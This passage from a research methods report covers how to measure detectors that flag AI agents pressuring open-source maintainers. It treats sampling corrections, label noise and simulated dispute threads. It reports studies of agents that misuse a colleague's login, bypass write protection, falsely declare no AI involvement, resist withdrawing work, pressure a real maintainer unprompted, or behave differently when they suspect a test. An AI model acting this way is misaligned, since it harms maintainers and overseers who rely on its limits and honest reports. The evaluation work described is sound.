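A thread that researchers found because it was famous shouldn't count toward the error rates, since its chance of selection is unknown and it therefore can't be weighted.

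### Verification bias

In medical research, verification bias occurs when a test's result influences who gets the definitive examination. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example of 500 people screened for cancer. Of the 100 with an abnormal scan, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among people with biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if cancer is as common in people without biopsies as in those with the same scan result who had one, about 67 people with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans have cancer, so the scan caught only about 57% of cancers.

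This correction is named after Begg and Greenes. For a detector, let *N*₁ be the number of flagged follow-ups and *q* the share of the checked ones that are pressure. Let *N*₀ be the number of unflagged follow-ups and *m* the share of the checked ones that are pressure. Then:

- False negative rate = *N*₀*m* ÷ (*N*₁*q* + *N*₀*m*)
- False positive rate = *N*₁(1 − *q*) ÷ [*N*₁(1 − *q*) + *N*₀(1 − *m*)]

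When the two groups are the only strata, this is the same calculation as weighting by the inverse of the chance of selection.

The correction assumes that, within each group, whether a thread was checked did not depend on whether it contained pressure. This assumption fails if annotators check only the unflagged threads that maintainers complained about. In a prostate cancer study by Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), described in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, 221 men tested negative on all three screening tests. One of them had a biopsy, and only because software had spotted a suspicious area on his scan, so his result had to stand in for the other 220. Day and colleagues repeat the recommendation to examine a random share of people who test negative. This is easy to do for detectors because reading an unflagged thread harms nobody.

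### A worked example

Suppose a detector flags 650 of 10,000 follow-ups. Annotators check all 650 and find 160 cases of pressure. They also check a random 500 of the 9,350 unflagged follow-ups and find 2 more.

| | Checked | Pressure found | Weight | Estimated pressure | Estimated legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 650 | 160 | 1 | 160 | 490 |
| Unflagged | 500 | 2 | 18.7 | 37.4 | 9,312.6 |

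The two missed cases imply about 37 misses in total, so the false negative rate is 37.4 ÷ 197.4, or about 19%. The false positive rate is 490 ÷ 9,802.6, or 5.0%.

Without the weights, the detector would appear to miss 2 of 162 cases of pressure, a false negative rate of 1.2%, and to flag 490 of 988 legitimate follow-ups, a false positive rate of almost 50%. Someone who believed these figures would probably raise the threshold, although the detector already misses nearly a fifth of the pressure.

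### How much can two missed cases show?

The 19% false negative rate is based on only two follow-ups in a random sample of 500, and another sample of that size could easily have contained none or five. The standard exact method for proportions gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.05% to 1.44% for 2 in 500. Applied to all 9,350 unflagged follow-ups, this interval implies about 4 to 134 missed cases and a false negative rate of roughly 3% to 46%. The false positive rate barely changes across this range, because adding or removing a hundred legitimate follow-ups has little effect on a total of nearly 10,000.

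Finding no pressure in a random 500 unflagged follow-ups would show, with 95% confidence, only that the false negative rate is below about 26%. If 0.6% of all unflagged follow-ups were pressure, which would be 56 missed cases, a sample of 500 would still contain none about 5% of the time.

Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because none of the women who tested negative and were examined had the disease. If one of them had had it, the figure would have been 70%. Webber (2012) points out in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that reporting only the best estimate can reward people for checking less, since a smaller sample is less likely to turn up a missed case. Webber was writing about searches of legal documents, but a company testing its own detector would have the same incentive.

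The textbook interval based on the normal distribution is unsuitable here. For 2 in 500, it gives a range of −14 to 89 missed cases, but the number of missed cases can't be negative. In Webber's simulations of large legal searches, 95% intervals of this type contained the true value only 86% of the time. The method Webber recommends starts from a weak assumption about each group's prevalence, updates it with the sample, and simulates the resulting range of rates. In the example, that range is roughly 5% to 42%. The method also works when researchers have checked only some of the flagged follow-ups.

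### When the labels are wrong

All of this assumes that the annotators' labels are correct. Because pressure is so rare, wrong labels can outnumber the real cases even when they are a small share of all labels.

The detector in the opening section missed 40 of the 200 cases of pressure among 10,000 follow-ups, or 20%. Suppose annotators label all 10,000. They recognize every case of pressure but mislabel 1% of the 9,800 legitimate follow-ups, or 98, as pressure. If their mistakes are independent of the detector's, the detector didn't flag about 93 of those 98. It then appears to have missed 133 of 298 cases, or 45%, while its apparent false positive rate stays at 5%.

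If the detector makes the same mistakes as the annotators, it looks better than it is, as in the earlier example of annotators who distrust agents. If the detector had also wrongly flagged all 98 follow-ups that the annotators mislabeled, it would appear to have missed 40 of 298, or 13%, and to have a false positive rate of 4%.

Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, found the same pattern with less accurate labels and a prevalence of 10%. When 10% of the reference labels were wrong, a classifier that caught 80% of cases appeared to catch 50% if the label errors were independent of its own errors, and 94% if they coincided.

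If researchers know how often the annotators are wrong, they can correct for it. Let *u* be the share of legitimate follow-ups that annotators label as pressure, and *v* the share of pressure that they label as legitimate. For the flagged and unflagged groups separately:

real pressure = (labeled pressure − *u* × size of group) ÷ (1 − *u* − *v*)

In the example with independent mistakes, *u* is 1% and *v* is zero. Label errors alone would produce about 93 of the 133 pressure labels in the unflagged group, and the formula recovers the 40 real cases. The formula is algebraically the same as a method that Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021) tested in simulations in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*. They found that the method was accurate when the two sets of errors were independent but failed when they were clearly correlated.

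The formula can also give impossible answers when prevalence is below 10%. With a *u* of 1%, annotators who read 500 unflagged follow-ups will wrongly label about five as pressure on average. If they label only two as pressure, the formula estimates a negative number of missed cases. *Counting the Uncounted* calls such corrected counts meaningless when prevalence is near one in a thousand and the classifier is not nearly perfect. Improving the labels is therefore better than relying on the formula.

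### Using a second label

A second person can label the same follow-ups without knowing the detector's score or the first person's answer. If two annotators each mislabel 1% of legitimate follow-ups and their errors are independent, they will both mislabel only about 1 in 10,000. Their errors probably won't be fully independent, because an ambiguous message can mislead both of them. Still, a follow-up is much more likely to be pressure if both annotators label it as pressure than if only one does.

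Getting a second opinion only on labels that contradict the detector is typically not recommended because it produces biased estimates, according to *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of methods for use without a perfect reference. An expert who rechecks only these labels can remove apparent errors by the detector, but can't find cases where the annotator and the detector were both wrong.

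The expert should therefore also review a random share of the cases where everyone agreed. Each reviewed case needs a weight that reflects both rounds of sampling, the one that selected it for the dataset and the one that selected it for expert review, as in one of the methods that *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) compares. In the example, each unflagged follow-up in the dataset represents 18.7 like it. If the expert reviews a random one in five of those that everyone agreed on, each reviewed one represents 93.5.

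A detector can influence the labels even when annotators don't see its results. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026), the second annotator labeled 98 items in a different order, without seeing the classifier's results or the first annotator's labels. A third person, who also saw neither, settled the disagreements. But the classifier affected which items were sampled and which reached the third person, so the study doesn't describe its final labels as independent of the classifier.

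Two labels can also be enough to estimate the annotators' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. One group of follow-ups provides only three proportions to estimate five unknowns, which is also too few for Dawid and Skene's method. The Hui–Walter method adds a second group with a different prevalence, so there are six proportions and six unknowns. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) forms its groups by classifier score, which would be easy to copy.

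According to *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, the method also requires that the two tests have the same error rates in both groups and make independent errors. Annotators may not satisfy either condition, since high-scoring follow-ups probably contain more borderline language. The method can also require very large samples. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* calculates that 50,000 samples would be enough to estimate a cattle test's 70% sensitivity to within about five percentage points. Paying an expert to review a few hundred difficult follow-ups would be far cheaper.

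### How many labels to plan for

For a rough plan, researchers need the rate they expect, *r*, and the margin of error they will accept, *d*:

number of cases = 1.96² × *r*(1 − *r*) ÷ *d*²

Researchers need about 1,800 legitimate follow-ups to measure a false positive rate of about 5% to within one percentage point, and these are easy to find. They need about 246 cases of pressure to measure a false negative rate of about 20% to within five points. If 2% of follow-ups contain pressure, finding that many cases means reading about 12,300 random follow-ups, more than the example contains.

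The next table shows how the interval in the worked example narrows as annotators read more unflagged follow-ups, assuming they keep finding pressure at the same rate.

| Unflagged follow-ups checked | Pressure found | 95% interval for the false negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 3% to 46% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 6% to 37% |
| 2,000 | 8 | 9% to 31% |
| 4,000 | 16 | 12% to 27% |

The last two intervals are somewhat too wide because the calculation leaves out how much of the unflagged group the annotators have already read. Even so, reading eight times as many follow-ups shrinks the interval to about a third of its width.

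Dividing the labels better between flagged and unflagged items also helps. Webber found that assigning 20% of the labels to flagged items and 80% to unflagged ones gave close to the narrowest intervals in a range of situations, but left too few labeled flagged items to estimate precision well. In the worked example, 57% of the labels went to flagged follow-ups.

Researchers can reduce the labeling work further by stratifying the unflagged follow-ups by score. Suppose 40 of the 9,350 are pressure, and 30 of these are among the 935 with the highest scores. If annotators read 250 from that top tenth and 250 from the rest, their estimate of the number of missed cases will typically be off by about 20, compared with 27 for a simple random sample of 500. A simple random sample would need about 840 follow-ups to be as accurate as the stratified one.

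Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, reduced labeling by up to half when they estimated how many toxic comments a keyword filter had missed. They recommend sorting items by classifier score into groups of equal size, labeling a small pilot sample from each, and then labeling more from the groups whose pilot labels vary most. A poor classifier can make this less efficient but can't bias the estimate, because people still assign the labels. Very small groups don't help when cases are rare, since most pilot samples will contain none.

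The low-scoring group still needs many labels. In the example, each follow-up drawn from it represents 34 others, so finding one polite threat there would nearly double the estimated number of missed cases. Skipping the group would avoid such jumps in the estimate, but it would require assuming that the detector never misses pressure that looks harmless.

### Threads from the same project or author

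The intervals so far are calculated as if each follow-up were independent, but a few people and projects can account for much of the pressure. Rahman, Imran and Damevski examined 16 people, out of about 100,000 participants, who appeared in a quarter of all toxic conversations. If the two missed follow-ups in the worked example came from the same agent, the annotators found only one campaign, and the correct interval is wider than 3% to 46%.

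Survey researchers estimate the loss with the design effect, 1 + (*k* − 1)ρ, where *k* is the number of follow-ups per thread and ρ is how strongly results within a thread resemble one another. If 500 follow-ups come from 50 threads of ten each and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 500 provide only as much information as about 263 independent follow-ups. The same formula applies when follow-ups are grouped by project or author.

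When there are many projects, researchers can calculate an interval for each error rate by resampling. They draw whole projects at random with replacement until they have as many as they started with, recalculate the error rates, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results for each rate form its interval. Projects that share an active author are not independent, so researchers should draw them as one.

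Resampling doesn't help when the annotators have found no missed cases, because every new sample also contains none and the interval shrinks to zero. A safer approach is to spread the labels out from the start by drawing one or two follow-ups per thread from as many projects as possible. A follow-up in a long thread then has a smaller chance of selection than one in a short thread, so it needs a larger weight.

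## Can simulated threads supply the missing examples of AI agents applying pressure?

Researchers can use simulated threads to test whether a detector recognizes the kinds of pressure they thought to include, but not to measure how common those kinds are. Even careful sampling won't find enough real examples, because people have publicly documented only a few cases of AI agents pressing maintainers. From the two described earlier, at matplotlib and in the AI Security Institute's test, researchers can't tell how a detector would handle an agent that politely repeats itself for a week. In a closed test environment, they can produce hundreds of such threads and know who controlled every account.

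### Error rates for each kind of pressure

A simulation can give a detector's false negative rate for each kind of pressure it includes. The overall rate also depends on how common each kind is, which the simulation's designers choose. For example, a detector that misses 5% of threats, 30% of false urgency and 60% of empty repetition would have an overall rate between 5% and 60%, depending on the proportions chosen.

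| Threats | False urgency | Empty repetition | Overall false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | One third | One third | 31.7% |
| 70% | 20% | 10% | 15.5% |
| 10% | 20% | 70% | 48.5% |

Researchers should therefore report a rate for each kind and leave the overall rate to random samples of real follow-ups.

How often simulated agents apply pressure also depends on the design. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) ran three coding models 100 times each in three situations. The models used a colleague's login without permission in 1% to 6% of runs, but got around a file's write protection in 87% to 94%. With an explicit rule against changing protected files, two of the models stopped doing this completely, and the third, Kimi K3, still did it in 13% of runs. None of these figures is the rate at which coding agents overstep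 in general. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) similarly warns that its own test scores depend on how many of the chosen scenarios could provoke the behavior at all.

### Building a thread

Suppose that researchers want to simulate disputes at the image library.

1. They copy the library as it stood on a past date. An ordinary copy includes the later history, in which an agent could look up how the maintainers really fixed the crash. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules in Open-Source Communities*, avoided this by starting with an empty repository and fetching only the chosen version and its past. The copy goes on a private code host. *SEVRA-BENCH* (2026) did something similar when it showed AI reviewers malicious pull requests with persuasive descriptions on Gitea, a code host that anyone can run privately.
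2. An agent receives the crash report and writes a fix. It should write its own, because a model may notice that it is continuing another model's work and behave differently, as Lim and Neo point out. Hidden tests then help show whether the fix works.
3. A simulated maintainer, played by another model or by a person, closes the pull request.
4. The agent gets several more turns, perhaps up to eight. It can comment, resubmit, write to a second maintainer, publish a blog post or open another account, all inside the closed environment. The maintainer answers some messages, ignores others and may eventually give a final answer.
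5. The researchers save the thread as the public would see it and keep a separate log of everything the agent did.

The log should also show which opportunities the agent came across. In some of Lim and Neo's runs, the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the colleague's login, so it had no chance to misuse the login. Similarly, if an agent never learns that it can open a second account, its run doesn't show whether it would invent supporters.

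### Agents that argue well and stop

If all the pressure in a dataset came from simulated agents and all the legitimate follow-ups came from people, a detector that flagged everything an AI wrote would make no errors on it. In a project where agents write 40% of the legitimate follow-ups, the same detector would have a false positive rate of 40%.

The simulation therefore needs agents that behave well, and it needs them in disputes that otherwise resemble the bad ones. Researchers can arrange this by crossing two choices, whether the rejection is right and what the agent's instructions are. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built their test scenarios in this way from four factors, including whether the agent worked alone or with a user, so that they could see what each factor changed. A set of 600 contested threads might look like this:

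| The agent's instructions | Rejection right | Rejection wrong | What the threads are for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the change merged by applying pressure | 100 | 100 | Examples of chosen kinds of pressure |
| Argue your case and accept a final answer | 100 | 100 | Legitimate follow-ups by the same models |
| Get the change merged | 100 | 100 | Whatever the agents do unprompted |

To fill both rejection columns, researchers can ask the same model for several fixes and pick one that fixes the crash and one that only hides it. The maintainer closes both by saying, "I can't reproduce this." Rejecting the bad fix is then right, though not for the reason given, while rejecting the good one is wrong unless there is another sufficient reason to reject it. As in a re-review, a person still has to check the code as well as the test results.

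Project rules are another source of right rejections. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, turned the documentation of 12 projects into 823 small programs, each checking one mandatory rule. They then had agents prepare 500 contributions, from the fix to the pull request. Agents given a link to the rules and told to consult them still broke 43.1% of the rules that applied. Researchers would therefore have plenty of rule-breaking contributions to choose from, although not every breach justifies rejection. They should check each breach by hand, because human reviewers accepted only 87.2% of a sample of the checking programs.

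In some legitimate threads, the agent should return five times, each time with new evidence, and some pressure threads should consist of a single threat. Otherwise a detector could score well by counting messages.

### What the agent was told and what it did

The simplest way to label these threads is to mark every follow-up as pressure if the agent was told to apply pressure. These labels require no extra work, but many would be wrong.

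In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's behavior can diverge from its instructions. They had a Google model try to change people's opinions on public policy. In one condition, they told it to use specific manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In the other, they told it only to change the person's mind and not to deceive them. An AI judge, which they had checked against human annotations, found at least one of eight manipulative techniques in 30.3% of responses in the first condition and 8.8% in the second.

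Labeling each response by the instructions that produced it would have meant that about 70% of the "manipulative" responses contained none of the eight techniques. An agent told to apply pressure might likewise refuse, forget the instruction, or make a technical argument in its first message that is good enough to make threats unnecessary.

Agents can also misbehave without being instructed to. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues' *Bloom* (2025) describes a tool that generates scenarios to measure a chosen behavior. For each of ten quirks, they compared a model instructed to have the quirk with the same model without the instruction. The tool could tell the two apart for nine quirks. The tenth was self-promotion, which the model did just as much without the instruction.

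Suppose 100 follow-ups come from agents told to apply pressure and 100 from agents told to argue fairly. Sixty in the first group and five in the second contain pressure. A detector that flags exactly those 65 makes no errors, but if we labeled each follow-up by its agent's instructions, the detector would appear to have a false negative rate of 40% and a false positive rate of 5%.

Annotators should therefore label what each agent did, using the same codebook as for real threads and without knowing the agent's instructions. The dataset should record those instructions in a separate field, where they can help show which models apply pressure without being told to.

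As with real threads, people have to check any labels that a model proposes. When an AI grader flagged some of Souly and colleagues' test runs as sabotage, the researchers reviewed a subset by hand and found that every flag they checked was a mistake. Human checkers can also depart from the codebook. Lim and Neo had a reviewer label 30 runs without seeing the AI judge's verdicts. For two of the three behaviors, the reviewer agreed with the judge on every case the reviewer could decide. For the third, editing files when the user had only asked a question, they agreed on only 7 of 10. The reviewer had ignored edits to comments and documentation, although the written definition included them. Lim and Neo kept the judge's verdicts.

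### Do agents drop their work when told to?

The existing experiment closest to a contested thread stops just before the dispute would begin. Yang and colleagues, who had earlier studied the AI rules of 67 projects, collected 106 small issues from 49 repositories with rules on AI contributions. They had four coding agents write a change and a pull request description for each issue. About 30 of the issues came from projects that ban AI contributions.

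No agent declined to contribute to those projects on its own. When the researchers quoted the ban in an instruction file that the agents load automatically, GPT-5.5 declined in 3 of 30 cases and the others never did. The researchers then cited the exact rule to agents that had broken the ban and asked them to withdraw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew in 7 of 30 cases, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 4 of 27, GPT-5.3-Codex in 2 of 30, and GPT-5.5 in none of 30.

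The agents complied much more often when the correction asked them to add to their work. Each agent ran the required tests at least 90% of the time after a reminder. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents follow instructions to extend their work but resist instructions to undo it.

An agent that keeps its patch might still accept a closed pull request without pressuring anyone. The agents had no maintainer to argue with, and the request to withdraw contradicted their original task of fixing the issue. GPT-5.5's zero withdrawals in 30 cases are also compatible with a real withdrawal rate of up to about 12%, and newer models may behave differently. Still, if agents rarely give up finished work when told to, it is worth finding out what they do when a maintainer rejects it, and simulated threads could continue from that point.

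Some agents in the study also falsely signed their work as Claude, or ticked a box to declare that no AI was involved. A dataset should therefore identify the model that wrote each follow-up by using the researchers' logs rather than the follow-up's text.

### Tools that generate scenarios

Researchers can simulate disputes instead of writing hundreds by hand. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a free tool for testing models in simulated scenarios and tried it on 14 models with 111 scenario descriptions. One model, the auditor, reads a description and plays the user and the entire computer environment. The model under test, the target, responds to the auditor, and a third model, the judge, scores the transcript. For a contested thread, the auditor would play the maintainer and the code host, the target would be the contributing agent, and the judge would propose pressure labels.

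Bloom is more automated. It works out what a behavior involves, invents scenarios that might provoke it, plays them out and scores the results. With its normal settings, a run can end as soon as the behavior appears. Threads with pressure would then tend to stop at the first threat while legitimate ones continued to the last turn, so a detector could learn to recognize pressure by thread length. Researchers should give both kinds of thread the same number of turns.

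Some tools build their scenarios from documented events instead of invented ones. *ANCHOR* (Song and Qi, 2026), for example, uses court records and has the auditor play a persistent malicious user.

An auditor looking for bad behavior can spoil the legitimate threads. Souly and colleagues found that their auditor sometimes changed harmless tasks into objectionable ones. In one case it turned a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about teaching models to do students' homework, which the model under test sometimes refused. A simulated maintainer should therefore know the reason for the rejection but not that the researchers are studying pressure. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) also warns that the context an auditor receives can affect the behavior it elicits, so researchers should vary the maintainer's background material.

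### Making the scenarios more realistic

*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measures realism by showing a model one simulated transcript and one real one and asking which is real. The realism win rate is the share of comparisons in which the model picks the simulated one, so 50% would normally mean it can't tell them apart. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool descriptions and code raised this rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. The model under test cheated on its programming tasks about as often as before.

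In other experiments, more realism did change behavior. After Petri 2.0 rewrote its scenarios and added a filter for implausible messages, the rate at which Claude models said they were being tested fell by a median of 47.3%. But some models also took surprising actions on their own initiative less often, probably because they missed opportunities for misbehavior that the new scenarios hid among ordinary details.

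In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the auditor drafted several versions of each message, and a copy of the model under test criticized them and picked the most realistic. The realism win rate rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8, and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. The conversations became longer and less blunt, and the models misbehaved differently. When GPT-5.5 had found wrongdoing, been curtly ordered to stand down and had nobody it could raise the matter with, it had often taken drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator. In the more realistic conversations it could reach someone, so it raised the matter with them instead. Sonnet 4.6 went along more often with harmful requests that arrived as part of routine work.

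Similarly, in a contested thread, an agent that gets a curt closing and then silence might write to the maintainer's employer, while one that gets answers might keep arguing in the thread. Researchers should vary how reachable the maintainer is. They also need to check that the rewriting hasn't removed the rejection, because Ahlqvist and colleagues found that greater realism made the auditor stray from the planned scenario.

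Lim and Neo cut real coding sessions partway through and had the auditor continue them. The continuations had a realism win rate of 0.42, and the real sessions scored 0.43, so the judge could hardly tell them apart. Scenarios that the auditor made up from scratch scored 0.29. The comparison used only ten sessions, but nearly all the variation in realism came from which session the auditor continued.

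A researcher could cut a real contested thread just after the rejection and continue it twice, once with an agent told to apply pressure and once with an agent told to argue fairly. The two versions would have the same code, maintainer and history, so a detector could distinguish them only by the follow-ups. However, the agent would be defending a patch it didn't write. It might also have seen the thread in training, which is a reason to use recent threads.

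### Models that recognize a test

An agent that suspects a test may behave better than usual. More capable models seem harder to fool. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' comparisons of ordinary Petri transcripts with real ones, Claude Haiku 4.5 mistook the simulated transcript for the real one 66% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 12% of the time, and Opus 4.7 3% of the time.

Souly and colleagues describe two ways a model can recognize a test. It may notice flaws in the environment, such as implausible files, which researchers can work to fix. It may also notice that the task is dramatic or unusual. When their simulation recreated ordinary coding tasks, the best model distinguished it from real sessions only 62% of the time, close to guessing. The same models recognized the sabotage scenarios much more easily. Kissane and colleagues found that even real conversations look like tests to a model if they involve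 harmful requests.

A rejected pull request is an ordinary event, so an agent should be less likely to suspect a test than if it were given a chance to sabotage AI research. Suspicion also matters less for testing a detector than for learning how agents behave unprompted. If an agent is told to threaten a maintainer and does so, the threat can test the detector even if the agent knows that nobody will read it. But the agent may write a more theatrical threat than it would send to a real person. Researchers should mark threads in which an agent mentions being tested and report error rates with and without them.

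### Uniform style and scripted maintainers

Simulated people tend to sound alike. According to *RealUserSim*, models playing users without special guidance match the style of real users only 6% to 8% of the time. When given written behavioral instructions, they exaggerate them. An agent told to "be insistent" may be so insistent that any detector would catch it, which would make the false negative rate look too low.

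Using several models and many differently worded instructions makes the simulated threads less uniform. Some of the instructions should name a goal without naming a technique. RealUserSim instead builds its simulated users from profiles of real people, extracted from more than 14,000 conversations. Profiles built the same way from real follow-ups could help, although they would contain few examples of agents applying pressure.

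Simulated maintainers are likely to be too nice. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) found that models playing users are too cooperative and make agents look more capable than they are with real people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) found that simulated users also expose different failures than real users do. A model playing a maintainer may explain every decision patiently or give in after two polite requests, and then the agent never faces the silence that might lead it to apply pressure.

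Researchers can reduce this problem by copying how real maintainers behave. Many of the rejections that Rabbi and colleagues studied came without an explanation, so a simulated maintainer should often reject pull requests without giving a reason. When it does give a reason, that reason can come from a real rejection. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* quotes a maintainer who closed a pull request because a larger one had absorbed it. Experienced maintainers who consent should play the part in some threads. If agents treat them very differently from the simulated maintainers, the scripted threads need revision.

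### Comparing simulated threads with real ones

One way to check whether simulated threads are realistic is to show people pairs of threads, one real and one simulated, and ask which is real. With 200 independent pairs, someone who is guessing will usually be right between 43% and 57% of the time, so a score of 70% would show that the simulation has recognizable flaws. People should also say how they recognized the simulated threads, so that researchers can fix those flaws.

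The two threads in each pair have to match in how badly the contributor behaves. Otherwise people may assume that the nastier thread is the fake one. Lim and Neo allowed for this by including 10 sessions with known misbehavior among the 30 real ones they used for comparison. Matching is easy for legitimate follow-ups by agents, because plenty of real ones should exist. But most real examples of pressure come from people, so someone who correctly picks the fake thread may only be recognizing AI writing.

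Being able to recognize simulated threads seriously undermines a detector only if being simulated predicts the pressure label. If half the simulated follow-ups contain pressure but only 2% of the real ones do, a detector trained on both can learn that anything that looks simulated is probably pressure. Researchers should therefore report results separately for simulated and real threads. They can also train a simple classifier on message length, punctuation and the number of messages. If it predicts pressure well, a more sophisticated detector could use the same features as a shortcut.

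A stricter check is to train a detector on one set and test it on the other. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Trained on | Tested on | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Other simulated threads | 8% | 3% |
| Simulated | Real | 35% | 6% |
| Real | Other real threads | 25% | 5% |
| Real | Simulated | 30% | 12% |

The detector misses 35% of pressure in real threads, far more than the 8% in the top row. In the last row, a detector trained on real threads also wrongly flags many legitimate simulated ones, perhaps because its training data included few polite agents. If the real test set contains only 40 cases of pressure, the true miss rate behind the 35% figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 50%, so small differences between rows could be due to chance.

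Researchers can run the same check within the simulation. They can train a detector on threads written by two companies' models and test it on threads written by a third company's model. They can also leave threads with invented supporters out of the training data and see whether the detector still catches them. A detector that fails has probably learned the style of particular models or the details of particular tricks.

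### Keeping the tests away from real projects

Researchers shouldn't stage these simulations on real maintainers. The test would take up the time and patience of the volunteers the detector is meant to protect, without their consent. It could also corrupt other people's data, because someone collecting threads from GitHub would count the staged pressure as real.

In a test by the AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent pressured a real project's maintainer although nobody had told it to, so instructing agents to leave real people alone isn't enough. AISI now wants evaluators to justify any internet access and to monitor agents while they run, and says that containment shouldn't depend on a model respecting its limits. Yang and colleagues let their agents use the internet normally, but their runs ended before anyone rejected anything, and an agent has more reason to look for other people to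 contact after a rejection.

Simulated threads should therefore run in an environment with no internet access. Researchers can supply local copies of the documentation and software packages an agent needs, along with an imitation email service and blog. They should also replace maintainers' names and addresses in the copied project, so that any message that gets out has no real recipient. An agent may notice that it can reach only a few sites and suspect a test. Researchers should accept that loss of realism, because otherwise an agent that may have been told to threaten people could contact real ones.

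## Where should the threshold be set when the two errors cost different amounts?

The best threshold is the point at which flagging a follow-up and leaving it alone have the same expected harm. A labeled dataset can show how often a detector makes each error, but someone still has to judge how harmful it is to exhaust a maintainer or lose a contribution. The threshold also depends on what happens to a flagged follow-up, since a private warning does far less harm than a ban.

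### The rule for a single follow-up

Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, C_FN the cost of a false negative, and *s* the probability that a follow-up is pressure. Flagging is a mistake only if the follow-up is legitimate, so it has an expected cost of (1 − *s*) × C_FP. Leaving the follow-up alone has an expected cost of *s* × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − *s*) × C_FP is less than *s* × C_FN, which rearranges to:

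*s* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is five times as harmful as a false flag, the threshold is 1 ÷ 6, or about 17%, and the project should flag some follow-ups that are probably legitimate. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives this rule and gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely genuine. The harm doesn't have to be financial, and Elkan also mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness.

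This version of the rule assumes that correct decisions have no cost, which is rarely true. The cost of each error should therefore be the cost of the wrong decision minus the cost of the right one for the same follow-up. For example, hiding a fair question deprives the contributor of an answer but saves the maintainer ten minutes of reading, so those ten minutes should be subtracted from the cost of the false positive. Elkan warns that people often measure costs from different starting points without noticing. A well-known set of loan data assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although refusing either has the same effect on the bank's cash. A project would make a similar mistake if it counted the time a maintainer spends on pressure the detector missed but not the time someone spends reading the pressure it caught.

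### When a score can serve as a probability

The rule works only if the detector's scores are calibrated, meaning that about 30% of follow-ups with a score of 30% are pressure. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that a detector with one fixed threshold needs to be calibrated only at that threshold. If the project acts on anything above 17%, it doesn't matter if only 75% of follow-ups with a score of 90% are pressure. Researchers can check calibration at the threshold by taking labeled follow-ups with scores just above and below it, applying the sampling weights, and calculating what share are pressure.

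Calibration alone doesn't make a detector useful. If 2% of follow-ups are pressure, a detector that scores every follow-up at 2% is perfectly calibrated, but it gives a threat the same score as a question.

Scores also need correcting when pressure is more common in the training data than in the project. The correction uses odds, the probability of pressure divided by the probability of a legitimate follow-up:

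corrected odds = scored odds × (odds of pressure in the project ÷ odds of pressure in the training data)

Suppose pressure made up 20% of the training examples (odds of 1 to 4) but makes up only 2% of the project's follow-ups (odds of 1 to 49). The correction then reduces a score of 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, to odds of 4 to 49. That is a probability of about 7.5%, well below the 17% threshold. The uncorrected score would have to reach 71% to justify a flag. Elkan's proof of an equivalent formula assumes that only the proportion of pressure has changed, so that pressure in the project looks like pressure in the training data.

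### Comparing two operating points

Researchers can compare thresholds even if the scores aren't calibrated, by adding up the costs of the errors at each one. With *p* for prevalence, *a* for the false positive rate and *b* for the false negative rate:

expected cost per follow-up = (1 − *p*) × *a* × C_FP + *p* × *b* × C_FN

In the same invented set of 10,000 follow-ups, 200 are pressure. At point A, the detector has a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 20%. At point B, which has a higher threshold, the rates are 1% and 50%. A false positive does one unit of harm and a miss does five.

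| | False positives | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point A | 490 | 40 | 490 + 200 = 690 |
| Point B | 98 | 100 | 98 + 500 = 598 |
| No detector | 0 | 200 | 1,000 |

The stricter threshold, B, is better, although it misses half of the pressure cases. Lowering the threshold from B to A would catch another 60 cases but add 392 false flags, about 6.5 for each additional case caught. A is therefore better only if a miss is more than about 6.5 times as bad as a false flag.

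The threshold rule gives the same answer. A flags 452 follow-ups that B doesn't, and only 60 of them (13%) are pressure, which is below the 17% needed. But 13% is an average, and some of the 452 probably have a higher than 17% chance of being pressure, so a threshold between A and B might work better than both.

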